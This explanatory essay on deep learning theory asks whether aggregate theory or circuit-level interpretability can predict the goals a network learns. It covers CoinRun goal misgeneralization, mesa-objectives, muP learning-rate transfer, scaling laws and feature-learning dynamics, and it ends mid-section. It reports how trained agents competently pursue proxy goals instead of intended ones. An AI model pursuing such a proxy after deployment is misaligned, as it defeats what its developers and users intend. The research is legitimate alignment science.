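# Aggregate theories of deep learning versus circuit-level explanation as ways to predict what goals a network learns

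## What is a learned goal, and at what levels can a network be described?

Deep learning is a way of building software by fitting a large mathematical function, called a neural network, to data. Engineers choose the network's general form and the data, and an automatic procedure called training sets the network's many adjustable numbers, called weights. Nobody specifies what the trained network should do in every situation, so researchers have to investigate what it has learned.

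Some researchers develop aggregate theories of deep learning, studying it as physicists study matter, through averages, limiting cases and a few large-scale quantities. Others work in mechanistic interpretability, taking trained networks apart to find the specific computations inside them. Aggregate theory has mostly dealt with how well networks perform, and mechanistic interpretability with how they carry out particular tasks. Whether either can predict the goal a network acquires in training is a separate question, which can't be answered without a definition of "goal".

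### Training, and what it leaves open

Training begins with random weights. A formula called the loss scores the network's outputs on the training data, and a lower score means better outputs. Gradient descent then computes, for all the weights at once, which small change would lower the loss fastest, and makes that change:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step many times. In reinforcement learning, the network's outputs are actions in some environment, and training adjusts the weights to raise the reward those actions earn, but the principle is much the same. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that a researcher can record every weight and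 gradient of a run, and that the real obstacle to a theory is complexity.

The loss, however, depends only on what the network does with the training data. Two networks can reach the same loss with different weights and then behave differently on new kinds of input. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification and compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 holds for 3 and 7 and also for 5 and 5.

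To look for the problem in practice, they trained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times each, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the initial weights). The models did about equally well on new data like their training data, but their performance differed on tests of unfamiliar conditions. This difference matters more than the drop in performance, because if the training data had simply been a poor match for the world, all the copies should have failed in the same way. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats variation between seeds as a further source of error that comparisons of medical imaging models should include.

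*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that such differences come from different algorithms inside the networks, so performance tests alone cannot establish how a model will behave in a new setting. This is a reason to study a network's internals, but it leaves open how detailed that study must be.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of how underspecification affects goals. The researchers trained a network on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin sat at the far right end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore required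 the same moves and earned the same reward throughout training.

Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened consistently across random seeds, even though the data did not determine which goal the agent would learn. Something about the network, the game or the training procedure favoured going right, and it may be possible to predict a regularity of that kind.

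The coin had some influence on the agent, so the usual summary, that the agent learned to go right and not to get the coin, is slightly too strong. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and the real agent missed it less often. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

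This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. The network stays capable in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal, because both fitted the training data. Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish this from incompetence, using a record τ of the agent's moves. Their method computes p_agt(τ), the probability of those moves averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ), the same average over "devices" that map each observation to a move without any aim. If the agent earns little reward but p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ), it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, using paths constructed for the test, the method gave a path to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, and a path that wandered off at random a probability of about 0.07. The calculation becomes intractable in larger environments,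 so for CoinRun the researchers had to propose a goal by hand and check it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out, for an idealized case, how much ambiguity in training is enough to allow a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that pursues a proxy goal. A proxy goal calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in training and for different behaviour in some new situations. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the analysis assumes that it may return any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, with scores running from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies fully pursues the proxy goal after deployment and does badly on the true goal. In the original CoinRun setting,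 α was zero.

They also prove that, in the ideal case, an adversary removes the problem by repeatedly choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of optimal performance. Practical versions reduced the problem but did not always eliminate it. The first theorem, however, establishes only that a bad policy exists among the acceptable ones. Which policy training returns depends on the biases of the network and the learning rule, which the theorem leaves out and a theory of learned goals would have to include.

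### Two readings of "goal"

A learned goal, or internalized objective, is the outcome a trained network's behaviour steers towards, including in situations unlike those in training. It may differ from the objective that training optimized. There are two ways to make this definition precise.

A network's learned goal can mean either the goal that best predicts its actions (the behavioural reading) or a target that it represents in its computations and that drives its choices (the internal reading). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws a strict version of this distinction between the "behavioral objective", which a system appears to optimize, and the "mesa-objective", which it actually uses while searching among possible outputs or plans. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, so it has the trivial behavioural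 objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but it has no mesa-objective because its designer did the searching. Since even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, identifying one is informative only when it predicts behaviour that the observer has not already seen. The internal reading may not apply to every network, because one that runs on a collection of habits may contain no such target. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the internal reading when it warns of "internally-represented goals" that carry over beyond the data used in a model's final training.

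The behavioural reading can be quite informative. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross, some in one stage and others in two stages with different targets. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. Nothing in training determined these choices, but they were fairly orderly. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Brown and Young then predicted the preferences from the training history alone. Although the networks had 4.8 million weights, they did this by simulating how just ten numbers per agent would change during training. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also worked for agents with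 two.

This is encouraging for a coarse theory of goals, with two reservations. First, Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so the experiment cannot directly measure how much a goal varies between otherwise identical runs. Second, the ten numbers match the four colours and six shapes in the mazes. The researchers knew beforehand which properties could matter, but nobody has such a list for a large language model.

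The two readings can also disagree. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and was used in training to correct the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the end wall permeable. An agent pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Its behaviour suggests the goal "go right", while the critic's values suggest "get to the wall". Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have led to the wrong prediction, although the critic is an imperfect stand-in for an internal goal because it takes no part in choosing moves after training.

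Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite disagreement in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes to a goal square, and trained a separate classifier to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true maze were right in the reconstructed one. Judged by behaviour alone, the model would therefore look less committed to the goal than it does when its inaccurate picture of the maze is taken into account. Some of the matches must be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves. Editing the model's activity at a single layer also did not change its moves, so the classifier may be detecting information that the model barely uses.

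### Three levels of description

A researcher looking for a learned goal can describe the same network at three levels. The most detailed is the list of individual weights. The weights and the input together determine what the network computes, but the list is nearly useless to a human reader.

Features and circuits make up the middle level. When a network processes an input, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a weighted combination of many of those numbers. Single neurons tend to make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, in which networks store more features than they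 have neurons by letting the features overlap.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four uses of "feature" in the field, from single neurons to the parts of a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into features, do not give a unique answer, so two researchers could divide the same network into different features and both have a workable description.

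A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that a circuit shows how components causally affect one another across layers, which a list of features does not. In the CoinRun agent, researchers might hope to find a feature for the coin, a feature for the end wall, and the connections from each to the choice of move. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method for graphing the steps a language model takes on a given prompt. Strictly, the graph describes a more readable replacement model that imitates parts of the original.

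The coarsest level consists of quantities that belong to the network as a whole, such as its loss, the overall size of its weights, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. Aggregate theories describe the network at this level. Simon and colleagues call the theory they see emerging "learning mechanics", and they say explicitly that it should not try to describe everything.

Their model is physics, and a gas shows why the approach can work. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and nobody can follow them. The pressure on the walls is nevertheless easy to predict. It comes from an enormous number of small collisions whose irregularities average out, and for a dilute gas it obeys

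P = NkT/V

where N is the number of molecules, T the temperature, V the volume and k a constant. Exchange the positions of a billion molecules and the pressure does not change. Physicists call the step from molecules to pressure coarse-graining: they replace a detailed description with a less detailed one that keeps what matters for chosen measurements. The step discards the position and velocity of each molecule, and no one can work back to them from the pressure. An engineer who wants to know whether a tank will burst loses nothing by this. Someone who wants to know where one particular molecule is has lost everything.

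Training loss is also a coarse-grained description. In CoinRun, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the right can have the same training loss, so a researcher cannot tell them apart by that number alone. Another summary quantity, perhaps a measure of how complex each solution is, might distinguish them.

A learned goal might be like the pressure of a gas, which a few large-scale quantities determine whatever the individual molecules are doing. Or it might be like the combination of a lock, which depends on how particular parts are arranged and can't be found by averaging over the metal. The answer could differ between the two readings of "goal", and it depends on what counts as a macroscopic quantity.

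Simon and colleagues compare three ways of studying deep learning to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics, mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is the psychology. They place learning mechanics farthest from the psychology, with mechanistic interpretability between them, connecting the two.

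## What has aggregate theory predicted correctly about large networks?

Learning mechanics may be far from the psychology of models, but it has made at least one quantitative prediction that holds in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The prediction concerns hyperparameters, the settings people choose before a training run, such as the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples used in each step) and the width (the number of neurons in each layer). A poor learning rate can ruin a run, and nobody can afford to train a very large model dozens of times to find a good one. Engineers would rather tune a small model and carry its settings over to the large one, a practice called hyperparameter transfer. The small model's learning rate is usually too high for a wider network, and the theory predicts how far to lower it.

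### The width rule

Consider one neuron in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output. It receives n inputs from the hidden layer below, where n is the width, and adds them up using its weights:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Before training, the weights are random numbers with a typical size of 1/√n, and the inputs have a typical size of 1. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum of n terms is only about √n times as large as a single term, and h has a typical size of about 1 at any width.

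The changes during training do not cancel. Many large networks use Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Each weight therefore moves by about η per step, whether its gradient is large or small. If a higher h would lower the loss, Adam raises the weights whose inputs are positive and lowers the weights whose inputs are negative. All n changes then push h in the same direction:

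Δh ≈ η|x₁| + η|x₂| + … + η|xₙ| ≈ ηn

A network twice as wide changes twice as much at each step. To keep the change the same, the learning rate has to fall as 1/n:

η(n) = η(n₀) × n₀/n

Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.01. A width of 8,192 is 32 times larger, so the rule predicts a best rate of 0.01/32, or about 0.0003. If the rate stayed at 0.01, each step would change every hidden neuron's activation about 32 times as much as in the small network.

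This argument covers weights that connect one hidden layer to the next. First-layer weights act directly on the data, and the number of inputs there does not grow with the width, so by the same reasoning their learning rate does not need to change with width. The argument is also rough, since it considers only one example and one step. But it does not depend on what the network is learning, so the same 1/n factor would apply to a network that translates French and one that plays CoinRun.

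### Infinite width, lazy training and rich training

Theorists derive the same rule more carefully by letting the width go to infinity. In a very wide layer, they can track the distribution of neurons rather than each neuron. Physicists similarly derive the law for a dilute gas by letting the number of molecules grow without limit, and the result still describes a real tank of gas.

The difficulty is that there is more than one infinite-width limit. As Simon and colleagues explain, the outcome depends on how quickly the network's final-layer weights shrink as the width grows. If they shrink as 1/√n, each hidden neuron's activity barely changes during training. The many tiny changes still add up to a large change in the output, so the network learns, but it does so with the features that its random initial weights happened to supply. Theorists call this lazy training. A lazy network is close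 to a straight-line approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f is the network's output for input x, and ∇f is the slope of that output with respect to the weights. Because the formula is linear in the weights θ, theorists can solve the training process exactly in some cases and predict the average error on new data. But the network does not learn features, and most theorists consider feature learning essential to deep learning's success.

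If the final-layer weights shrink as 1/n, the hidden neurons have to change more to produce the same change in the output. Their features then adapt to the data even at infinite width, which is called rich training. The same distinction appears in networks of ordinary size. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019), which Simon and colleagues reproduced, a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" with three. When the researchers multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

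The difference between lazy and rich training matters for learned goals because a lazy network can learn new behaviour without forming any new internal features. It could therefore perhaps acquire a goal in the behavioural sense. It is harder to see how it could acquire one in the internal sense, since forming a new representation of its target would presumably require some hidden activity to change.

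Yang and Hu (2021) showed that every way of scaling a network's settings with width leads to one of these two limits, provided that training neither blows up nor becomes trivial. They named the version with feature learning the maximal update parameterization, or μP. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) sets out the three conditions that define it. As width grows, the signals entering each layer should have a stable size at the start of training, the output should have a stable size during training, and each layer's features should change by an amount that neither vanishes nor blows up. Solving for these conditions gives the initial size of the weights and the learning rate for each type of layer and optimizer. For hidden layers under Adam, they give the 1/n rule.

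Yang and colleagues (2022) turned this into a practical method. With the usual settings, the best learning rate for a transformer falls as the network gets wider. μP includes this dependence on width in the formula for the learning rate, so engineers tune only a constant multiplier, whose best value stays nearly the same as width grows.

### Why transfer works at realistic widths

A theory of infinite width cannot guarantee this success, because real networks are finite. Even the infinite case took time to prove. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof for deep linear networks, which have many layers but lack the nonlinear steps that let ordinary networks compute complicated functions. As these networks get wider, the best learning rate approaches a fixed value above zero under μP, but approaches zero under the standard settings. *Quantifying Hyperparameter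 Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that Hayou held the first and last layers fixed, obtained a speed of convergence only for the first step of training, and had to assume for later steps that there is a single best learning rate.

The speed matters in practice because tuning at width 256 would be useless if the best learning rate settled down only at a width of a million. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how fast it must settle. Suppose that, as the width n grows, the gap between the best achievable loss and its infinite-width value shrinks as n^(−α), and the gap between the best learning rate and its own limit shrinks as n^(−β). Near the best learning rate, loss is roughly a quadratic function of learning rate, so missing the best rate by a small amount b raises the loss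 by an amount roughly proportional to b². The extra loss from using a small network's learning rate in a huge one therefore shrinks as n^(−2β). Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if this extra loss shrinks faster than the gap in the best achievable loss, which requires β > α/2. They prove that, for large budgets, tuning a small network and then training a large one beats tuning the large one directly under this same condition.

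They then trained small Llama-style transformers, with four layers and widths up to 2,048, on text from Wikipedia. The learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal at every larger width, even though the loss was still falling. The reducible loss, the part that a wider network can remove, fell as n^(−0.52), where n is the width, or by about 30% for each doubling of the width.

Ghosh and colleagues propose an explanation for this difference. They estimated how much each weight update lowered the loss and split that reduction among directions within each weight matrix. The 60 most important directions per matrix accounted for most of the improvement and contributed nearly the same amount at every width. The benefit of a wider network came from the many remaining directions, which had little influence on the best learning rate. The evidence is qualitative, because measuring the rates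 precisely in realistic networks would take too much computation, but it fits the observed transfer well.

The same work contains cases where transfer is poor. In one artificial task, the network judged whether a point in 64 dimensions lay inside a ball, and the best learning rate kept drifting as the width grew, even under μP. In another, the best rate for widths up to 8,192 became clearly worse in wider networks. Transfer was also less reliable in the Wikipedia experiment when the researchers replaced Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer that spreads each update more evenly over many directions. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on the task and the optimizer as well as the width.

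Ghosh and colleagues found that in two-layer networks trained on small photographs, learning was stable across widths for easy examples but changed with width for hard ones. If the examples that separate an intended goal from a proxy are usually rare or difficult, a small network would be a poor guide to how a large one learns from them. This is a conjecture, since their study was not about goals.

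### Deeper networks

Researchers have extended the approach from width to depth, the number of layers, with less agreement. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total. If there are L layers, theorists can multiply each result by 1/L or 1/√L. With 1/L, the results add up like terms that line up, so the total changes smoothly from layer to layer, while with 1/√L they add up like terms that mostly cancel, and the total moves more like a random walk.

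Simon and colleagues cite Dey and colleagues (2025), who show that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions in these two limits. Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which limit is more important. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that learning rates uncontroversially transfer across depth with the 1/L choice, although the layers may then learn less varied features, and that the evidence for other choices is mixed. The researchers also used the theory to correct the design of nGPT, a transformer variant that keeps its internal signals at a fixed length. nGPT did not show learning rate transfer at first, but after they rescaled its settings, transfer was essentially perfect and performance did not suffer.

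The correct exponent also depends on how the layers are connected and scaled. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) derives a common depth rule for image networks and transformers. It builds on an earlier result in which the best learning rate falls with depth L as L^(−3/2), so a network four times as deep needs one-eighth of the learning rate. These results are good evidence that depth has regular effects, but engineers do not yet have one rule that applies everywhere.

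### Scaling laws and the edge of stability

The best-known regularities in deep learning are scaling laws. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, puts it, the training loss falls predictably with the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computation. For model size, a common form is

L(N) = L∞ + A/N^α

where N is the number of weights, L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and A and α are constants. Researchers fit the constants to a series of small runs and then extrapolate to a large one. This is extremely useful for deciding how to spend a computing budget, but it is a weaker kind of prediction than the 1/n rule. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no existing theory can reliably calculate α in advance from the data and the architecture. It has to come from experiments.

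Sharpness, the upward curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction, also follows a regular pattern. Cohen and colleagues (2021) used plain gradient descent, with the whole dataset at every step, to train three types of network to classify small photographs. Sharpness rose at first and then hovered at or just above 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This is called the edge of stability.

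The number 2/η has a simple origin. Suppose that the loss along one direction is ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x_new = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so the sharpness λ must be less than 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.02, the limit is a sharpness of 100. Above that, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

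If the loss were a perfect parabola, training would then fail. In real networks, the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which reduces the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat training as a smooth path plus these oscillations, and their predictions of the weights' path closely match experiments. However, the exact account covers training on the full dataset at each step, whereas large models use small random batches. Theorists also lack a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

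### Laws that hold for one recipe

A scaling law describes a particular combination of architecture, optimizer and data. Wilson (2026) shows in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that changing the architecture can change the law's exponent. The largest changes came from letting the network grow during training, for example by passing the signal through the same layers more times. One such model, with 7.4 billion weights, matched a 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks using about one-twentieth of the computation, and the advantage grew with scale.

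Data matters at least as much. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest budget they tested, improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in model design. They compared the models on benchmark questions because losses are not comparable between models trained on different datasets.

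A recent case is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is measured as log-perplexity, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organization METR, analyses the record, which covers 13 models tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

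A fixed scaling law would not produce this bend if computation had grown by a steady factor each year. Under a power law, each multiplication of computation removes a smaller amount of loss, so progress should slow down. The bend therefore needs another explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and used spare computing power as well. That is plausible, and gw presents it as the leading explanation without claiming certainty. Part of the bend could also be an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility and that the test set is small. If the acceleration is real, extrapolating the 2022–2025 trend would have given badly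 wrong predictions for 2026, even though scaling laws within each training recipe may have held throughout.

### Has the theory been useful?

*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, responds very sceptically to Simon and colleagues. The reviewer thinks the field has mostly explained what practitioners already knew. Hyperparameter scaling is the main exception, but the reviewer argues that engineers could find those rules by experiment or derive them from toy models. Deep learning engineers also told the reviewer that they had not found the academic theory useful for language models. This claim is hard to weigh because it rests on an unknown number of private conversations.

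Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of language models will take a long time, but argue that "local theories" of small parts of the process are already useful without a theory of the whole. Their examples include hyperparameter scaling, scaling laws, some optimizers, and methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. They also concede that the theory behind μP concerns the infinite limit and does not fully explain how well transfer works in practice.

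A commenter on the review offered a different defence, arguing that deep learning theory is now good enough for us to infer from its failure to explain advanced language models that the missing complexity is probably in the data. The reviewer replied that researchers already had strong evidence for this in 2016, when experiments showed that networks can memorize random labels. A network that fits random labels cannot generalize from them, so any explanation of generalization has to refer to what the network is trained to learn.

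The reviewer seems right that the basic width rule needs little theory, since a calculation about one neuron gives the correct exponent. The fuller theory is useful in harder cases, such as separating lazy from rich training or repairing a design in which transfer fails. But its usefulness to engineers doesn't show that this kind of theory could describe a goal. If one neuron with random inputs gives the right exponent for a transformer, the exponent cannot depend on most of what distinguishes the transformer from that toy model, including what the transformer has learned to do.

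### Why predicting the loss does not predict the goal

The best learning rate, the loss and the sharpness are each a single number that reflects very many weights or examples. They are predictable largely because they are insensitive to detail. For example, full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.02 tends to settle near a sharpness of 100 in quite different networks, so an observer who measures 100 learns almost nothing about which solution the network has found.

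Loss is more informative, because a lower loss means better predictions. But even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show which of two goals a network learned if both score equally well in training, as the two goals in CoinRun did.

A small amount of data that distinguishes two goals does not help much in inferring the goal from the loss. Suppose the goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training examples, and the wrong behaviour adds at most c to the loss on each of those examples. The difference in goals then changes the average loss by at most αc. If one example in a thousand distinguishes the goals and c is 1, that is at most 0.001. A forecaster would have to predict the loss more precisely than that to infer the goal, and slightly better or worse performance on ordinary examples could still hide the difference. The difference in behaviour could matter a great deal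 after deployment if the situations that distinguish the goals became common.

A further problem for language models is that the best-studied loss is pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That later stage teaches models to solve problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If models with similar pretraining losses can differ this much in ability, they can presumably differ in their goals as well.

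Aggregate theory can also predict things about a network's internals that the loss does not reveal. In the student–teacher experiment, the loss fell in both the lazy and the rich case, but a single coarse quantity, the output multiplier, determined whether the hidden neurons lined up with the teacher's three directions. Theories of rich training also predict the order in which a network learns different features, which could matter when a proxy such as "go right" is easier to learn than the intended goal.

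## Can theory predict which features a network learns first?

Theorists can calculate exactly the order in which deep linear networks learn features. These networks have no nonlinear steps, so their layers multiply out to a single matrix and can compute only what one layer could. Training is more complicated, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how this training proceeds in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, and later theories of feature learning build on their solution.

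### The two-layer linear network

Suppose a network has to predict the properties of living things from their names. Many properties, such as moving about or having leaves, differ between animals and plants, while fewer differ between birds and fish. Each of these distinctions corresponds to a mode, which is a pattern in the inputs together with the pattern in the outputs that accompanies it. A mode's strength s measures how strongly the two patterns are correlated. The modes come from the singular value decomposition of the matrix of input–output correlations, and the strengths are the singular values.

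The exact solution rests on these assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened, which means that they are uncorrelated with one another and equally variable.
- The initial weights are aligned with the modes, so that each mode has its own route through the hidden layer and does not interfere with the rest.
- For each mode, the weights in the two layers start out equal and small.
- Training uses squared error, the whole dataset at every step, and a learning rate so low that progress is effectively continuous.

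Each mode then involves only two numbers: a weight p from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and a weight q from there to the output pattern. The network reproduces the mode with strength a = pq, and the mode adds ½(s − pq)² to the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight down the slope of this expression:

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

Here τ sets the unit of time, and a lower learning rate makes it longer. By the product rule, the strength a changes at a rate of q times the change in p, plus p times the change in q:

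τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a)

Since p and q are equal, p² and q² are both equal to a, which leaves

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This equation produces an S-shaped curve. While a is close to zero, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, but from such a small start that the network's output barely changes. Then it rises steeply, and it levels off as it approaches s. Integrating from the starting value a₀ gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

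t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

With a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 reaches half its final value after about 1.33τ, when a mode of strength 1 has reached only 1.4% of its own. The weaker mode reaches half its final value after about 3.45τ. The network would therefore appear to learn the two modes one after the other, although both grow from the start.

The order depends on the network having more than one layer. In a single-layer network with whitened inputs, the equation for a mode is τ dw/dt = s − w, and a mode that starts from zero reaches half its final value after 0.69τ, whatever its strength s. In the two-layer network, each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight, so small differences in growth rate have time to compound.

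Saxe and colleagues tested the solution on an artificial family tree of 32 items with 1,000 properties each. Linear networks with small random weights, which violate the alignment assumption, still followed the calculated curves fairly closely. So did a nonlinear network whose neurons applied tanh, an S-shaped function, though the researchers warned that this match probably depends on the problem. According to Simon and colleagues, smaller initial weights, more layers, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen the tendency to learn strong modes first.

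### Moving between plateaus

When the modes have well-separated strengths, the loss has long plateaus between sudden drops. On each plateau the weights are near a saddle, a point where the slope is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. Training is slow there because the slope is nearly zero. Theorists call the whole process saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) show why nonlinear networks can learn in the same stepwise way. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network behaves as if it had one neuron fewer. A wide network can therefore act like a narrow one for a long stretch of training. It approaches the best solution the narrow network could reach, which is usually a saddle in the wide network. It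 then leaves the saddle by using one more neuron, approaches the best solution with that extra neuron, and so on.

This gives a definite meaning to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simpler solutions first. A simpler solution is one that needs fewer units. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative, it has fewer kinks. In an image network it uses fewer filters, and in a transformer it uses fewer attention heads, the components that bring together information from different positions in a text. The definition refers only to the architecture, so a solution that seems simple to a person may not be simple in this sense.

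The mechanism behind the staircase also varies. In linear networks, the data determine the pace of learning, as in the calculation above. In a simplified form of attention, differences between the random initial weights matter as well, because growth is faster than exponential. If two units obey dv/dt = v² and start at 0.010 and 0.009, the smaller has reached only 0.083 by the time the larger reaches 1, so an initial lead of about 10% has grown to a twelvefold difference.

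Zhang and colleagues used this distinction to make predictions, which their simulations confirmed. Adding units shortened the plateaus in the attention model but hardly affected the linear network. Giving all modes the same strength removed the plateaus between modes in the linear network but only shortened them in the attention model. The theory also implies that the staircase should disappear when the random initial weights are large. Tanh networks probably do not follow the theory in general, even though one matched the calculated curves on the family tree.

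Their analysis of the training path covers only two-layer networks, and for deeper ones they rely on simulations and a conjecture. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove part of the deep case in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. When a deep ReLU network with small weights leaves its starting point by the best route, a single direction dominates the weight matrices in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, this direction is stronger than any other by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 at layer 16. The result covers the first escape, and later ones are still an open problem.

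### Alternating gradient flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns the qualitative staircase picture of the loss into a procedure that predicts when each drop will occur, how large it will be and which feature the network will learn. The procedure applies to two-layer networks with very small initial weights. It divides the neurons into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still close to zero.

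The error that the active neurons leave is r(x) = y(x) − f(x), where y is the correct output and f is the network's output. Each dormant neuron i has a utility:

Uᵢ = average over the data of fᵢ(x) · r(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is the neuron's own small contribution to the output. The utility is high if this contribution matches the remaining error, so that enlarging the neuron would reduce the loss. The procedure then alternates between two steps:

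1. The active neurons stay fixed while each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that gives it the highest utility. Its size grows as its utility accumulates, and the first neuron to reach a threshold becomes active.
2. All the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a new error, from which the procedure calculates new utilities for the remaining dormant neurons.

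In the simplest cases, a dormant neuron grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its utility. If two neurons start at the same size and their utilities stay constant, the one with half the utility takes twice as long to become active.

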